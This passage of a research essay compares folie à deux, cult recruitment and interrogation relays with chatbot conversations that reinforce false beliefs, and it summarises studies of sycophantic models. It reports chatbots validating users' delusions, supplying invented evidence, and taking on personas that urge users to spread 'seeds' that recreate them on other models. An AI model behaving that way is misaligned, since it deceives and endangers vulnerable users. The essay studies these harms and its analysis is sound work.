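Srivastava and Borkar (2010), in *Folie a famille*, describe a family whose beliefs weakened without treatment. A man in Goa with untreated schizophrenia believed that people in the neighbourhood meant to kill him and his family. He guarded the gate all day and kept his wife and three children indoors. After three years they believed it too. The police took him to hospital, where he stayed for about two months. His family visited only twice and refused any treatment, but their conviction faded. Being away from him may have helped, or they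 may have changed their minds because nobody was guarding the gate and they could meet the neighbours. When he was better, they refused to live apart from him.

Most recent cases are less clear because the secondary also took medication. *Folie à deux* (Andrea, Zsuzsanna and Ibolya Anna, 2026) describes a Hungarian mother and son who shared delusions about their bodies and had both stopped eating solid food. The son was eating it again within days of their separation. But he already had schizophrenia and was taking haloperidol, an antipsychotic, so his improvement can't be credited to the separation alone.

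*Shared Psychotic Disorder in Old Age* (Schopfer and Eshmawey, 2022) describes a case from Geneva in which separation had the opposite of the expected result. A mother in her seventies and a daughter in her fifties had lived in near-total seclusion for ten years after the father died. An electrician who came to do repairs saw their condition and called an ambulance. The hospital put them on separate wards and gave both antipsychotics. The mother, whom the doctors took to be the primary, lost her delusions of persecution within a few weeks, while the daughter recovered only partly. The daughter also revived her mother's ideas when she visited, and the staff had to limit the visits strictly. The doctors diagnosed the daughter with severe depression with psychotic symptoms, which might explain why she recovered more slowly. They may also have been wrong about which of the two was sustaining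 the delusion by then.

Separation isn't always possible. Zuckerberg, Carter and colleagues (2023), in *Folie À Trois*, treated a woman who believed that a businessman had stolen her documents. Her sister believed it too. The sisters lived together and the patient had nowhere else to go, so the doctors recommended "psychological separation" instead, meaning that she should get back in touch with other relatives, friends and her church. While she was in hospital, another patient who had befriended her began to claim, as the first woman did, that staff were going through her belongings. The second patient stopped soon after the first woman went home, but she may have been getting better for other reasons, since she was in hospital for an illness of her own.

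Arnone and colleagues concluded that separation had been insufficient in many cases. Only eight of their 42 secondaries were treated with separation alone, and many took medication. But they inferred this from the treatments doctors chose, without comparing how patients fared under each. If a doctor prescribes an antipsychotic on the first day, nobody can tell whether separation would have been enough. Their conclusion is probably still right for some patients, because delusions outlasted a separation in an earlier case of their own.

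Pronier's figures are old but more encouraging. Of 60 secondaries whose later history he knew, 42 recovered. He counted people who died of other causes among the 18 incurable cases, so the true recovery rate may be a little higher. He thought it was very important to separate the pair early, because a belief that had lasted for years tended to persist.

### The households that nobody writes up

For every pair in these reviews, there must be many households in which one person had a delusion and nobody else took it up. Perhaps a sister got bored with the subject in the first month, or a husband started working late to avoid it. If listener fatigue does protect people, it worked in homes like these, but no doctor would write a case report about the sister or the husband.

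The published pairs can't make up for this gap, however many there are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that journals have reported ten pairs, and that the secondary had stayed closely involved in nine and had withdrawn in one. Suppose also that the ten came from 1,000 households, with one relative in each. If half of the relatives had withdrawn, then 9 in 500 of the involved relatives became deluded, against 1 in 500 of the others, and withdrawal helped. If only 100 had withdrawn, the rates would be 9 in 900 and 1 in 100, which are the same. The ten case reports would be identical in both situations, so they can't show whether withdrawing protects people.

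The high rate of isolation has the same problem. It may mean that a lack of other company lets delusions spread, but nobody has counted the people with delusions who live in isolated households where the belief doesn't spread. There could be many, because delusions cut people off. The father in Goa, for example, locked his family in because of his delusion. Some of the isolation may also have come from tired or frightened listeners leaving, as Lemert's work would suggest.

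Estimates of how common the disorder is don't help much. Marotte and Dantin (2026), in *Folie à deux*, cite one of 1.7 to 2.6 percent, which Schopfer and Eshmawey describe as a share of psychiatric hospital admissions. It would be more useful to know what share of people who live with someone deluded develop delusions themselves, but Andrea and colleagues say there is too little information about how often this happens to relatives.

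Pronier came closest to providing a comparison group by looking at asylum staff. He found fifteen asylum doctors who had become mentally ill, but he couldn't trace any of the illnesses to a patient's influence. He thought staff were safe because they expected to hear delusions, weren't intimate with the patients and heard a different story from each one, so his explanation didn't involve fatigue.

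Two of his family cases also include a relative who heard the delusion at home and didn't adopt it. A man with two deluded daughters rejected their claims as absurd while his wife, who didn't believe them either, was alive. After she died he came to agree with his daughters, and he was still deluded after doctors had separated all three. Eugène G.'s son also disagreed with the delusion in his home, and both of his parents got worse after he went to prison for theft in 1890. The wife and the son seem to have protected family members by staying and disagreeing, rather than by getting tired and leaving. But these are only two cases, and both sceptics appear in the record only because their households lost them.

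The case reports show that a listener's tiredness doesn't reliably stop a false belief from spreading, since Pauline was exhausted and still came to share her sister's delusion. They can't show how often a relative has avoided sharing a delusion by getting bored or going to bed early.

To find that out, researchers would have to follow the families of people with new delusions from the start, whether or not anyone else became deluded, and record who kept listening and who pulled back. Relatives who pull back may have been sceptical to begin with, so researchers would need to ask about that early on. They would also have to track the patient, because a sister may escape the delusion by moving out while the patient still holds it as strongly as ever.

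## Cults, interrogation and online groups: persuasion that continues when one person tires

Pauline wore herself out because she faced her sister's delusion more or less alone. In a group, one person can go to bed while another keeps talking. Police forces, religious movements and online communities worked this way long before chatbots existed, and their history gives some idea of how nearly endless talk affects people's beliefs.

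These groups often reverse the roles in the midnight phone call, where the believer talked and the listener got tired. In a prison or at a recruiting weekend, the people talking want to plant a belief in the listener. Three questioners working eight-hour shifts can keep going indefinitely, so the person they question tires first, and if he can't leave, his fatigue helps them.

### Questioning in relays

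Hinkle and Wolff (1956), in *Communist Interrogation and Indoctrination of "Enemies of the State"*, described old police methods that the Communists had refined by trial and error. They were doctors in New York who advised the US Department of Defense, and they had examined released prisoners and consulted experts on the Soviet and Chinese police. They did not find the scientific technique, called brainwashing, that many Americans in the 1950s thought Communist governments had invented.

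The KGB, the Soviet state police, usually gave a prisoner one interrogator. Sometimes two officers alternated, one friendly and one hostile, and a new officer might replace one who made no progress. The work was tiring, and an interrogator who turned friendly would often tell the prisoner that it was as tiresome for him as for the prisoner. But the officer could go home between sessions, and the questioning resumed, nearly always at night, until the prisoner signed a confession.

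Meanwhile the guards kept the prisoner from recovering. They left the light on in his cell and could wake him whenever he fell asleep. Hinkle and Wolff counted fatigue and lack of sleep among the most effective pressures, partly because they dulled a prisoner's alertness. Weeks alone also made him so desperate for company that he might look forward to the interrogations and try to prolong them. By then he might say whatever his listener seemed to want, and no longer distinguish what had happened from what might have happened.

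In China the relay was more complete, because cellmates kept up the pressure between interrogations. After a first confession, a prisoner usually shared a cell with about eight others, who were supposed to reform him. Lectures, discussions and self-criticism filled the day until bedtime, and the formal lectures alone could take up 56 hours a week. When he came back exhausted from an interrogation, his cellmates surrounded him and shouted accusations for hours, which prisoners called "the struggle". This let the interrogator rest while the prisoner got no break. He couldn't just nod along either, as tired listeners usually do, because his cellmates attacked anyone who repeated the right phrases without conviction.

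These methods were much better at producing confessions than beliefs, and they often failed to produce even confessions. Interrogators in Korea pressed 78 captured American airmen to confess to germ warfare, and 38 did. Newspapers called former prisoners "brain-washed" when they came out of China praising their captors. Hinkle and Wolff found that these people had been estranged from their own society for years, had few friends at home, and already sympathised with much of what their captors taught. Even so, most drifted back to their earlier views after several months.

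Other prisoners left with some distorted beliefs about current events, since nobody in prison had been allowed to contradict the official version. They then began what Hinkle and Wolff called "reality testing". They talked to friends, read old magazines, and compared what they found with what their captors had told them. Within months, most had returned to roughly their original beliefs.

So up to four years of nearly unbroken persuasion could wear off quite quickly once people could check what they had learned. But the prisoners in this follow-up had gone home to countries where almost everyone disagreed with their captors. Hinkle and Wolff also described young Chinese recruits at Communist training schools, who kept their new fervour as long as they stayed active in the group. Since the prisoners had endured hunger, pain and fear as well as talk, no one can tell how much the talk contributed.

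### Weekends without a moment alone

The Unification Church, a religious movement founded by the Korean preacher Sun Myung Moon, used much gentler methods. In the 1970s it recruited young people in Britain and America through residential workshops, and newspapers accused it of brainwashing them. According to a 1984 Spectator review of the sociologist Eileen Barker's *The Making of a Moonie*, members never left a guest alone and flattered him constantly. Someone in Liverpool told Barker she had a beautiful nose. At a farm run by people who called themselves the Family, a recruit named Chris couldn't even go to the bathroom by himself, according to The New York Review of Books.

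Members of the Unification Church, working as a group, could keep up praise for a whole weekend, which no single host could have done. In *Brainwashing and the Moonies*, Galanti (1984), an anthropologist, described a weekend she spent at one of the church's camps in northern California, posing as a schoolteacher. She expected her hosts to keep her short of sleep and protein, but she got up at half past eight or nine and ate three meals and about two snacks a day. When she made up a simple dance for the talent show in five minutes, at least a dozen people told her how great it was. She enjoyed the praise even though she knew that members did this on purpose and that former members called it "love bombing".

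The lectures bored Galanti and didn't change her beliefs, but the weekend changed how she felt about the people. When a friend collected her at the end, she said she'd had a great time and asked him to remind her what was so bad about the Moonies. Galanti thought that members won guests over emotionally first, so that they would stay long enough for the beliefs to follow. If she was right, the target's exhaustion is useful to an interrogator but isn't essential to persuasion. But the church was under heavy criticism by then and had become more open about its identity, so earlier guests may have had a harder time.

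To measure how often such weekends succeeded, Barker followed more than a thousand people who attended residential workshops in the London area in 1979, as she recalls in *Stepping out of the Ivory Tower* (2011). Ninety percent did not join, and most of those who did left of their own accord within two years. The Spectator, citing her book, reports that 10 percent joined for more than a week and 4 percent were still full-time members two years later. According to Barker, Marc Galanter's American study of 104 potential recruits had very similar results.

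These guests were interested enough to give up a weekend, so the same treatment would presumably have worked on an even smaller share of people chosen at random. Some of the 10 percent might also have joined without it. Nobody ran the same workshop for a second group who could go home each evening, so we don't know how much the unbroken company added. That company can hardly have had an overwhelming effect. Still, 40 in 1,000 is a lot of people to go from a weekend workshop to a movement that might ask them to sell flowers in the street for long hours and marry a stranger.

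### Daily contact and outside friends

John Lofland and Rodney Stark had watched the same church when it was a tiny group on the American West Coast in the early 1960s. Their paper *Becoming a World-Saver* set out seven conditions for a full conversion. Four concerned the recruit's situation beforehand: long-standing unhappiness, a religious way of looking at problems, a search for a new faith, and a turning point such as losing a job or leaving school. The other three were a close bond with a member, weak ties to anyone outside who might object, and finally "intensive interaction" with the group, meaning daily and even hourly contact.

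The last condition separated people who merely agreed with the group from those who devoted their lives to it. The group's first missionary in the area, whom Lofland and Stark call Miss Lee, persuaded five neighbours and friends that her message was true, but for many months they did little about it. Then she moved in with two of them, a few dozen yards from the homes of two others, and before long they were giving the group all their money and time. One of them recalled that whenever somebody's faith wavered, somebody else's was still firm. This is also a kind of relay, because people who live together seldom all doubt at the same time, and those who still believe can help those who waver, while a person alone has to get through the doubt without help.

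Most of the converts had nobody outside the group who was close enough to notice what was happening. Lofland and Stark describe an exception, a newly married student who was growing attached to the group while his wife became more and more embarrassed by it. One evening he rushed in before a prayer meeting and said in tears that he was finished with them. He left because he didn't want to lose his wife, though he still thought the message was probably true. He stopped believing it months later, after he had stopped seeing the people who shared the belief.

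In *The Lofland-Stark Conversion Model*, Snow and Phillips tested the seven conditions against Nichiren Shoshu, an American Buddhist movement, using 330 detailed testimonies from members, some published and some spoken. The testimonies supported two of the conditions well: a bond with a member and intensive contact. Meetings took place four evenings a week, and each newcomer had a leader whose job was to stay in constant touch. But weak ties to people outside the movement were unnecessary. Friends or relatives had recruited 82 percent of the converts, and many converts got on better with their families and roommates afterwards.

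Snow and Phillips suggested that the difference came from the two movements themselves. The Buddhists lived at home and tried to look respectable, so their families had less to object to. A relationship outside the movement can only hold someone back if the other person disapproves and says so, or at least looks as unhappy as the student's wife did.

The testimonies came only from people who had converted, so they have the same weakness as the case reports on shared delusions. Many newcomers may have gone to four meetings a week for a month and then lost interest.

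At least one group recruited people without long contact. Balch and Taylor (1977) joined a cult whose two leaders, known as Bo and Peep, promised to take their followers away in a UFO. People usually decided to join after spending less than six hours with the leaders or any of their followers. Balch and Taylor thought that most of them had been exploring similar ideas for years and so needed little persuading. Members had to give up friends and relatives only after joining, and Balch reports that many parents never heard from their children again. The isolation therefore can't explain why people joined, though it may help explain why some stayed.

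*When Prophecy Fails* (1956), a study of a UFO group by Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter, used to be the standard evidence that company can keep a failed belief alive. The group's leader, Dorothy Martin, had predicted a great flood for December 1954. The book reported that when it didn't come, the believers who had waited together kept their faith and began looking for converts. Kelly (2025), in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, argues that Martin recanted, her group broke up and the recruiting stopped. According to The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, Kelly worked from periodicals of the time, notes by one of the three researchers and evidence about the members' later lives. If he is right, the members' support for one another didn't keep the belief alive, and the book is poor evidence that company can do so.

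### Absent outsiders and distrusted ones

The student's wife could influence him because he cared what she thought. A soldier in Oklahoma, also described by Lofland and Stark, wrote to his family about his new faith, and his mother wrote back calling him a fanatic. The letter hurt him badly at first. Then he remembered that other members had faced similar rejections, and he decided that he was sharing in God's suffering. His mother was still in touch and still disagreed, but he had begun to treat her disagreement as a sign that he was right.

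The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen names this difference in *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles* (2020). Members of a bubble don't hear from people who disagree, perhaps by accident, while members of an echo chamber hear from them but have learned to distrust them. New information can burst a bubble, but it may deepen the distrust in an echo chamber, because members have been warned to expect attacks from outside and each attack makes the warning look accurate.

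Hinkle and Wolff's released prisoners behaved like people coming out of a bubble, since reading a stack of old magazines and talking with friends helped them a great deal. The soldier was in an echo chamber, or on his way into one. Some parents of Unification Church members paid "deprogrammers" to kidnap their adult children and argue them out of their faith. Barker says that many of these children returned to the movement more fanatical than before and no longer trusted their parents. The parents who used kidnapping may have been those with the most committed children, but being locked in a room could plausibly confirm a warning about the outside world.

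Nguyen thinks people leave echo chambers when they come to trust somebody outside. His example is a student from a prominent white nationalist family who eventually renounced the movement after a Jewish classmate kept inviting him to Friday dinners. The classmate did not tire of him, and the student probably would not have changed his views if the invitations had stopped after the second dinner.

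Like-minded people can quickly push one another further in the direction they already lean. For *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007), David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie brought together about sixty people from two Colorado cities, liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs. Participants discussed global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples in small groups from their own city, and gave their opinions privately before and after. The Boulder groups became more liberal and the Colorado Springs groups more conservative. This happened in a single session, before anyone could have run out of stamina.

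Less exposure to like-minded people afterwards may not reverse the effect. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023), Brendan Nyhan and colleagues worked with Facebook's parent company, Meta, to reduce the content 23,377 American users saw from politically like-minded sources by about a third for three months around the 2020 election. The users saw more from the other side and less uncivil language, but their views didn't become measurably less extreme, and they were no less likely to believe false claims.

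The two experiments are compatible. In Colorado, people talked face to face and had to reach a group decision, while the Facebook users scrolled through a feed that still contained plenty of agreement. Few people in either experiment were probably deluded. Still, the Facebook result casts some doubt on the idea that hearing less agreement is enough to weaken a belief. When a listener tires, the believer likewise just hears less agreement for an evening.

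### Agreement at any hour

People can easily find others who share their political opinions. Someone who believed that a secret agency was putting thoughts into his head used to have much more trouble finding people who agreed with him. Ms. Tennant took her story to one office after another and met mostly polite officials. By the early 2000s, she could have looked online for people with similar beliefs.

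The British psychologist Vaughan Bell and three colleagues collected ten accounts of mind control for *"Mind Control" Experiences on the Internet* (2006), all published by self-described victims on their own web pages. Three psychiatrists rated the accounts independently and saw strong signs of psychosis in them. Bell's team then mapped the links between such sites and found that the people behind them formed a community. Someone convinced that a machine was reading his mind could go online at any hour, find others who said the same had happened to them, and follow their links to more.

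This created a problem for psychiatry. Under the American diagnostic manual in use at the time, a belief wasn't a delusion if other members of the person's culture or subculture ordinarily accepted it. Taken literally, this meant that if a few dozen people with the same delusion built enough websites to form a subculture, their belief would no longer count as a delusion.

Bell and colleagues studied what people had written, so they couldn't say whether reading it made anyone's beliefs firmer. Reading it may also have comforted some very lonely people. A web page is there all night, but it can't respond to what happened to the reader that afternoon. Forum members can, and on an international forum somebody is usually awake. They take over from one another much as the cellmates in China did, although nobody has organised them and anyone can log off.

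### Spiralism

In 2025, people began posting mystical messages from chatbots about spirals, recursion and awakening machines, and forming groups around them. Adele Lopez, an AI researcher, named the phenomenon "spiralism". In *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), she reports going through hundreds, possibly thousands, of accounts on Reddit and a few other sites. She repeatedly found that a user's chatbot had taken on a persona, a character with a stable name and manner, and that its messages encouraged the user to spread the word and help others awaken similar personas.

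Users spread the word by setting up subreddits, Discord servers and personal websites and by publishing long manifestos, according to CivAI's *Parasitic AI*. They also posted "seeds", texts meant to bring out the same behaviour in other people's chatbots, and kept "spores", descriptions detailed enough to recreate a persona on another company's model, such as moving it from GPT-4o to Claude. If a company withdrew a model, the user could therefore brief a replacement and continue the conversation. CivAI estimates that some such project developed in about 30 percent of cases. That estimate covers only the cases people noticed, and users who start websites are much easier to notice, so the true share may be lower.

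Spiralism's members may have had little contact with one another, although it looks at first like a new religion with a very energetic membership. Brinsa (2026), drawing on reporting by The Verge, says in *A Religion With No Church* that many of the accounts attracted little or no response. Some adherents seemed to be writing more for the training data of future models than for living readers. If that is right, spiralism lacked a form of support that the earlier groups had. Miss Lee's converts could support one another when somebody wavered, while many spiralists apparently had only the chatbot and the knowledge that strangers were posting similar things.

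It isn't clear how many spiralists were deluded. Lopez calls psychosis the exception and thinks many cases did the user no overall harm, though she considers most of them parasitic. In a comment under her post, she adds that most adherents seem to take the ideas at least somewhat seriously and feel hopeful about being part of a new era. She suspects that much of their motivation is an "inflated self-importance" which the chatbots encouraged. Lasègue and Falret would have counted that as something to gain from believing. But Lopez says she didn't want to psychoanalyse strangers, and she was reading public posts, in which a person who enjoys cosmic role-play with a chatbot may write much the same thing as a person who believes every word.

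### Which factor recurs

Prolonged talk is the least consistent of the possible explanations for conversion. The UFO cult's recruits needed less than six hours, while nine out of ten of Barker's guests went home unconverted after a weekend with the group. Intensive contact did seem to matter in both studies, but mainly for people who had already made friends in the group and half accepted what it taught.

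Loss of outside ties is more common in these cases. The prisoners who came out of China praising their captors had few friends at home, and most of Miss Lee's converts had nobody close enough to interfere. The timing also fits in at least some cases. The student gave up his faith after choosing his wife, and the prisoners regained their old views after returning to their friends. The Buddhists are the clearest exception, though many of their friends and relatives were also members. When a remaining friend or relative did object, as the soldier's mother did, distrust could make the objection useless. It therefore seems to matter most whether believers still have someone outside the group who disagrees with them and whose opinion they trust.

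For the man with the physics formula, this means his sister matters more than his friend's need to get up early. If he trusts her and sees her on Sunday, one night of excited talk probably won't settle the matter, whether he talks to a person or a chatbot. But if he has stopped seeing her, or has decided she is too conventional to understand, ending the conversation at one in the morning is unlikely to help him much.

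## How a chatbot and a user can strengthen a false belief together

Suppose the man with the physics formula has stopped seeing his sister and spends his nights with a chatbot instead. Her absence may explain why nobody corrects him, but not why his belief would get stronger. Many researchers think the belief strengthens through a loop in which his messages shape the chatbot's replies, and the replies shape what he believes when he writes the next message. If they are right, a chatbot's endurance matters because it lets the loop run more times.

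### How the loop works

In the cycle that Olisaeloka and colleagues propose, people first use a chatbot for something mundane, such as work, and find it helpful. They then bring it more personal or philosophical questions, partly because they are less afraid of being judged. So the man probably has some reason to trust the replies by the time he mentions his formula.

The reply is likely to be favourable because of how companies train chatbots. People score samples of a model's answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026), in *Technological folie à deux*, point out that these scores carry the raters' biases. People tend to prefer information that fits their existing beliefs, and to reason towards conclusions that comfort them. A model can therefore learn to validate beliefs because validation feels good to a rater at the time, even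 if it doesn't help users in the long run. Dohnány and colleagues compare this to judging academics by how often others cite them, which also replaces something people value with something they can measure.

Customers also push companies to make chatbots agreeable. Nielsen and Osler recount that OpenAI made ChatGPT less agreeable after a public outcry about its flattery, then made it friendlier again within weeks because many users found the new version cold.

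A chatbot can also add to the user's idea. If a user writes that his formula explains gravity, the chatbot may agree and then supply a derivation and a name for the theory, which gives him more to believe. In *Characterizing the spiral*, Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026) call this "hyperpersonalized generation", new material that fits one user's ideas and history. They connect it to listener fatigue. Human partners eventually get tired or irritated and disengage, they write, while a chatbot may keep exploring a worrying line of thought indefinitely, and a longer conversation allows more personalised replies. They offer this as a hypothesis still to be tested.

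Each exchange then becomes part of the text that shapes the next reply, sometimes along with material stored from earlier conversations. By two in the morning, that text may contain forty claims by the man and forty endorsements from the chatbot, so a reply calling the formula nonsense would be unlikely.

The chatbot may make its side of this adjustment quickly. Augustin and colleagues cite an analysis of 1,319 conversations with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, in which the chatbot adapted its language mostly to the user's first message, while users moved towards the chatbot's language gradually. The analysis covered word choice, so it doesn't show that beliefs change at the same pace.

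### Why each reply feels like new evidence

The loop also needs a user who treats the replies as evidence. If the man thought the chatbot would praise any formula, he would learn nothing about his own from its praise. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) worked out what happens when a user doesn't realise this.

Batista and Griffiths imagine someone who is trying to work out a rule from examples and tells a helper his current guess. An unbiased helper ignores the guess and takes the next example from the world. A sycophantic helper picks an example that fits the guess. That example may be true, but it is no evidence for the guess, because the helper would have found a fitting one whether the guess was right or wrong. The guesser mistakes it for an independent observation and becomes more confident. Batista and Griffiths prove that, averaged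 over many such people, beliefs get no closer to the truth even as each person grows more confident in his own guess.

They then tested this by asking 557 people to guess the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers had to be even, but most people first think of something narrower, such as numbers that go up by two. In each of three rounds, participants stated a guess and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. Between rounds, a chatbot running on GPT-5.1 gave them another sequence.

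| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| From a random list of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| To contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| To fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| With no special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

So the ordinary chatbot had much the same effect as one told to confirm people's guesses. In another version, Batista and Griffiths told the chatbot to make people feel intelligent, and 11.8 percent of participants found the rule. Compliments may therefore do less damage in this kind of task than examples that look helpful.

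The puzzle took about five minutes and nobody had a stake in the answer, so it is very different from the situation of a man who thinks he has overturned physics. People who saw the random sequences were also the most likely to leave without giving a final confidence rating, which makes the 57-point fall less certain. But the experiment does show that people can become more confident without getting closer to the truth, even when every example they see is genuine.

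### The simulated conversations

Dohnány and colleagues called the loop "technological folie à deux" and simulated it with two copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. One copy played a worried employee, and the other played the chatbot. The employee began every conversation by saying that the team had gone to lunch without inviting them and asking whether this was deliberate.

The researchers varied the employee's initial level of paranoia and gave the chatbot one of six characters, ranging from one that reinforced paranoia to one that asked questions. Each pairing held ten conversations of ten turns, for a total of 300 conversations. Another copy of GPT-4o-mini rated every message for paranoia on a scale from 1 to 10.

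Paranoia spread in both directions. A more paranoid message from the chatbot predicted a more paranoid reply from the employee (regression coefficient 0.374), and the employee's messages predicted the chatbot's replies in the same way (0.450). Both estimates controlled for which characters were talking, how far the conversation had progressed, and how paranoid each speaker had already been.

This is decent evidence that a language model's replies become more paranoid when the messages it receives do, but, as Dohnány and colleagues acknowledge, it is very weak evidence about people. The employee was also a language model, so it may have become more paranoid simply because it was continuing a paranoid text. The researchers had also told some of the chatbots to be paranoid, so we can't tell from the results how often an ordinary chatbot would reinforce a user's suspicions.

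The simulation is even less informative about fatigue, since ten turns would hardly have tired out a human listener. The simulated employee also couldn't ask a colleague about the lunch, or get bored with the subject and go to bed, as a real one could.

### Which partner is the primary?

Nielsen and Osler object to calling the chatbot version a *folie à deux* because that seems to make the chatbot the primary, the psychotic partner who passes a delusion to a healthy user. They find it peculiar to attribute psychosis to a chatbot.

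The comparison works better the other way round, with the man as the primary and the chatbot as the secondary, like the eye doctor's servant. Brosnahan and Lipińska (2026) describe roughly these roles in *Speaking to No One*, where the user supplies the belief and the emotional investment, and the chatbot confirms the belief and keeps the story going without believing any of it.

Pauline held out against her sister for some time, but a chatbot in the role of the secondary may endorse the man's formula in its first reply. When that happens, there is no long struggle like the one Lasègue and Falret described, which at least exposed the patient to somebody's disagreement.

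Brosnahan and Lipińska add that a chatbot's objections carry little weight because the chatbot has nothing to lose. A man whose sister says she can't listen to this any more may worry about losing her, but he may put a chatbot's refusal down to company rules. This is a philosophical argument, and the Toronto recruiter's case counts somewhat against it, since he gave up his belief after Gemini told him it was almost certainly false.

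If the user is the primary, the old evidence on separation is less encouraging because it mostly concerns the recovery of secondaries. Separating Eugène G. from Louise helped him but not her, and taking away a user's chatbot puts the user in Louise's position.

Clinicians have reported little so far, and their reports are mixed. Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues (2026) write in *Playing with the dials of belief* that a brief break from the chatbot may weaken conviction in some cases, while in others the delusion persists, perhaps because the user was already vulnerable to psychosis. Some of the users who improve may be closer to secondaries. A user who had no unusual beliefs until a chatbot's reply suggested one is more like Eugène than Louise.

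### How even a perfect reasoner could spiral

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model to test whether only gullible people would fall into such a loop. The model's imaginary user is an ideal Bayesian, meaning someone who adjusts her beliefs to new evidence exactly as probability theory requires.

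She is unsure about a yes-or-no question, such as whether vaccines are safe, and in the model the true answer is that they are. Each round of conversation has four steps:

1. The user voices an opinion, which she draws at random according to her current belief. If she is 70 percent sure that vaccines are dangerous, there is a 70 percent chance that she says so.
2. The chatbot looks up two relevant facts. Each has a 3 in 5 chance of pointing towards the truth and a 2 in 5 chance of pointing away from it.
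3. The chatbot reports one of them. An impartial reply picks a fact at random and states it correctly. A sycophantic reply gives whatever will best support the opinion she has just voiced, even if that means inventing it.
4. The user updates her belief on the assumption that the reply was impartial.

The proportion of sycophantic replies, which Chandra and colleagues call π, ranges from 0 to 1. They take 50 to 70 percent as a rough estimate for real chatbots. The user starts at even odds, and each conversation lasts 100 rounds. They count a conversation as a catastrophic spiral if she becomes at least 99 percent sure of the false answer at any point. They ran 10,000 conversations for each value of π they tried.

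In this model, each reply multiplies or divides the user's odds by 1.5, so she becomes 99 percent sure of the false answer once replies supporting it outnumber the others by twelve. This hardly ever happened with an impartial chatbot, because the facts tend to support the true answer. Even if the conversation never ended, a standard theorem shows that the chance of honest evidence ever making her that sure of the false answer would be at most 1 in 99.

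Sycophancy removed that protection. Spirals were significantly more common even when only one reply in ten was sycophantic. When every reply was sycophantic, half the conversations ended in a spiral. Those replies contained no information about vaccines, and the user became certain of whichever answer she happened to favour early on. As a false belief grows, she voices it a little more often and so gets more support for it, even though the chatbot in the model isn't trying to convince her of anything.

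Chandra and colleagues also tried a chatbot that made up claims at random, regardless of the user's opinion. It misled some users too, but fewer, because its errors didn't follow what they already believed.

They then tested two remedies. In the first, they stopped the chatbot from inventing anything, so a sycophantic reply could only choose the more agreeable of two true facts. This reduced the number of spirals but didn't eliminate them. In the second, they told the user that the chatbot might be sycophantic and let her estimate how often. She did much better, and a very sycophantic chatbot lost some of its influence because its flattery was easy to detect. But when between 10 and 50 percent of the replies were sycophantic, she still spiralled more often than with an impartial chatbot. Combining the remedies didn't fully solve the problem either, probably because selective truths are harder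 to detect than inventions.

The model leaves out most of what a human listener provides. The user never talks to anyone else, and her confidence doesn't fade between rounds. She also starts at even odds, which is high for a belief as unlikely as the man's formula. Chandra and colleagues found that a more sceptical start made spirals less common but didn't change the overall pattern.

An ideal reasoner can't be deluded in the psychiatric sense. If she became 99 percent sure that vaccines were dangerous, a dozen contrary replies would bring her back to roughly even odds, whereas a deluded person would explain them away. The model therefore explains how a user might become confident, but not how the belief becomes fixed. Nielsen and Osler object more broadly to accounts of this kind. They think long conversations with a chatbot can change a person's whole sense of what is real and shared with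 others, not just how likely a statement seems.

### A worked illustration of length

Chandra and colleagues varied the chatbot's sycophancy but kept every conversation at 100 rounds. Simple arithmetic with invented numbers illustrates what a difference in endurance could do.

Suppose the man starts by thinking there is a 1 percent chance that his formula is right, or odds of 1 to 99, and that each affirming reply multiplies those odds by 1.2. After *n* replies, his odds are 1.2ⁿ/99. They first exceed 1 after the 26th reply, when he thinks the formula is more likely right than wrong.

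Suppose he talks instead to a friend whose replies are just as affirming, but who has a 10 percent chance of stopping after each one. The chance that she continues after each of the first 25 replies and gives a 26th is 0.9²⁵, or about 7 percent. She gives ten replies on average, and after ten he is only 6 percent sure. A chatbot can always reach the 26th reply if he keeps writing.

Endurance matters even more when the agreement is mild. If each reply multiplies his odds by only 1.1, he needs 49 replies to pass even odds. The friend lasts that long about 0.6 percent of the time, while the chatbot lasts as long as he does. Mild agreement that would be harmless from a friend could therefore add up when it comes from a chatbot.

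The calculation depends heavily on the man treating every reply as fresh evidence. If each reply instead counted for a tenth less than the one before, because he had heard it already, even an endless supply would have the effect of only ten full-strength replies, and his belief would never get past 6 percent. Morrin and colleagues suggest that a chatbot's memory, stable persona and warm tone may make its statements seem more reliable. They also cite an experiment in which longer answers made users more confident, although the extra text was no more accurate. Features like these might keep the man from discounting repeated replies as he would a friend's repeated compliments.

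If each reply instead divides the man's odds by 1.2, 26 replies take him from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 11,000. Morrin and colleagues mention trials in which conversations with a chatbot over several turns lowered people's belief in conspiracy theories. A longer conversation multiplies whatever effect the replies have, so a tireless chatbot that disagreed with the man would be better for him than one that gave up early.

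### What happens overnight

People also leave the conversation and come back to it. Suppose the man gets ten affirming replies a day, which multiply his odds by about 6.2, and then sleeps. Some of his doubt may return by morning. This is easiest to measure in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds, because each reply adds the same amount. If half the accumulated gain survives the first night, he wakes with about 2.5 times his starting odds, because halving the gain in log-odds means taking the square root of 6.2.

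This table shows how strongly he believes in the formula at the end of each day:

| End of day | Half the gain survives each night | Three quarters survives | All of it survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| 2 | 13% | 20% | 28% |
| 3 | 20% | 41% | 71% |
| 4 | 24% | 60% | 94% |
| 7 | 27% | 85% | over 99% |

If half the gain survives, his belief levels off at about 28 percent and never reaches even odds. If three quarters survives, it passes even odds on day four. At first he still wakes up doubtful, but by the morning of day eight he believes in the formula before he writes anything. With these numbers, his belief eventually passes even odds only if more than about 60 percent of the gain survives.

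The last column is relevant to whether breaks help. If no doubt returns overnight, 26 replies spread over three days have the same effect as 26 in one sitting. Breaks, including those forced by session limits, help only if some doubt returns during them.

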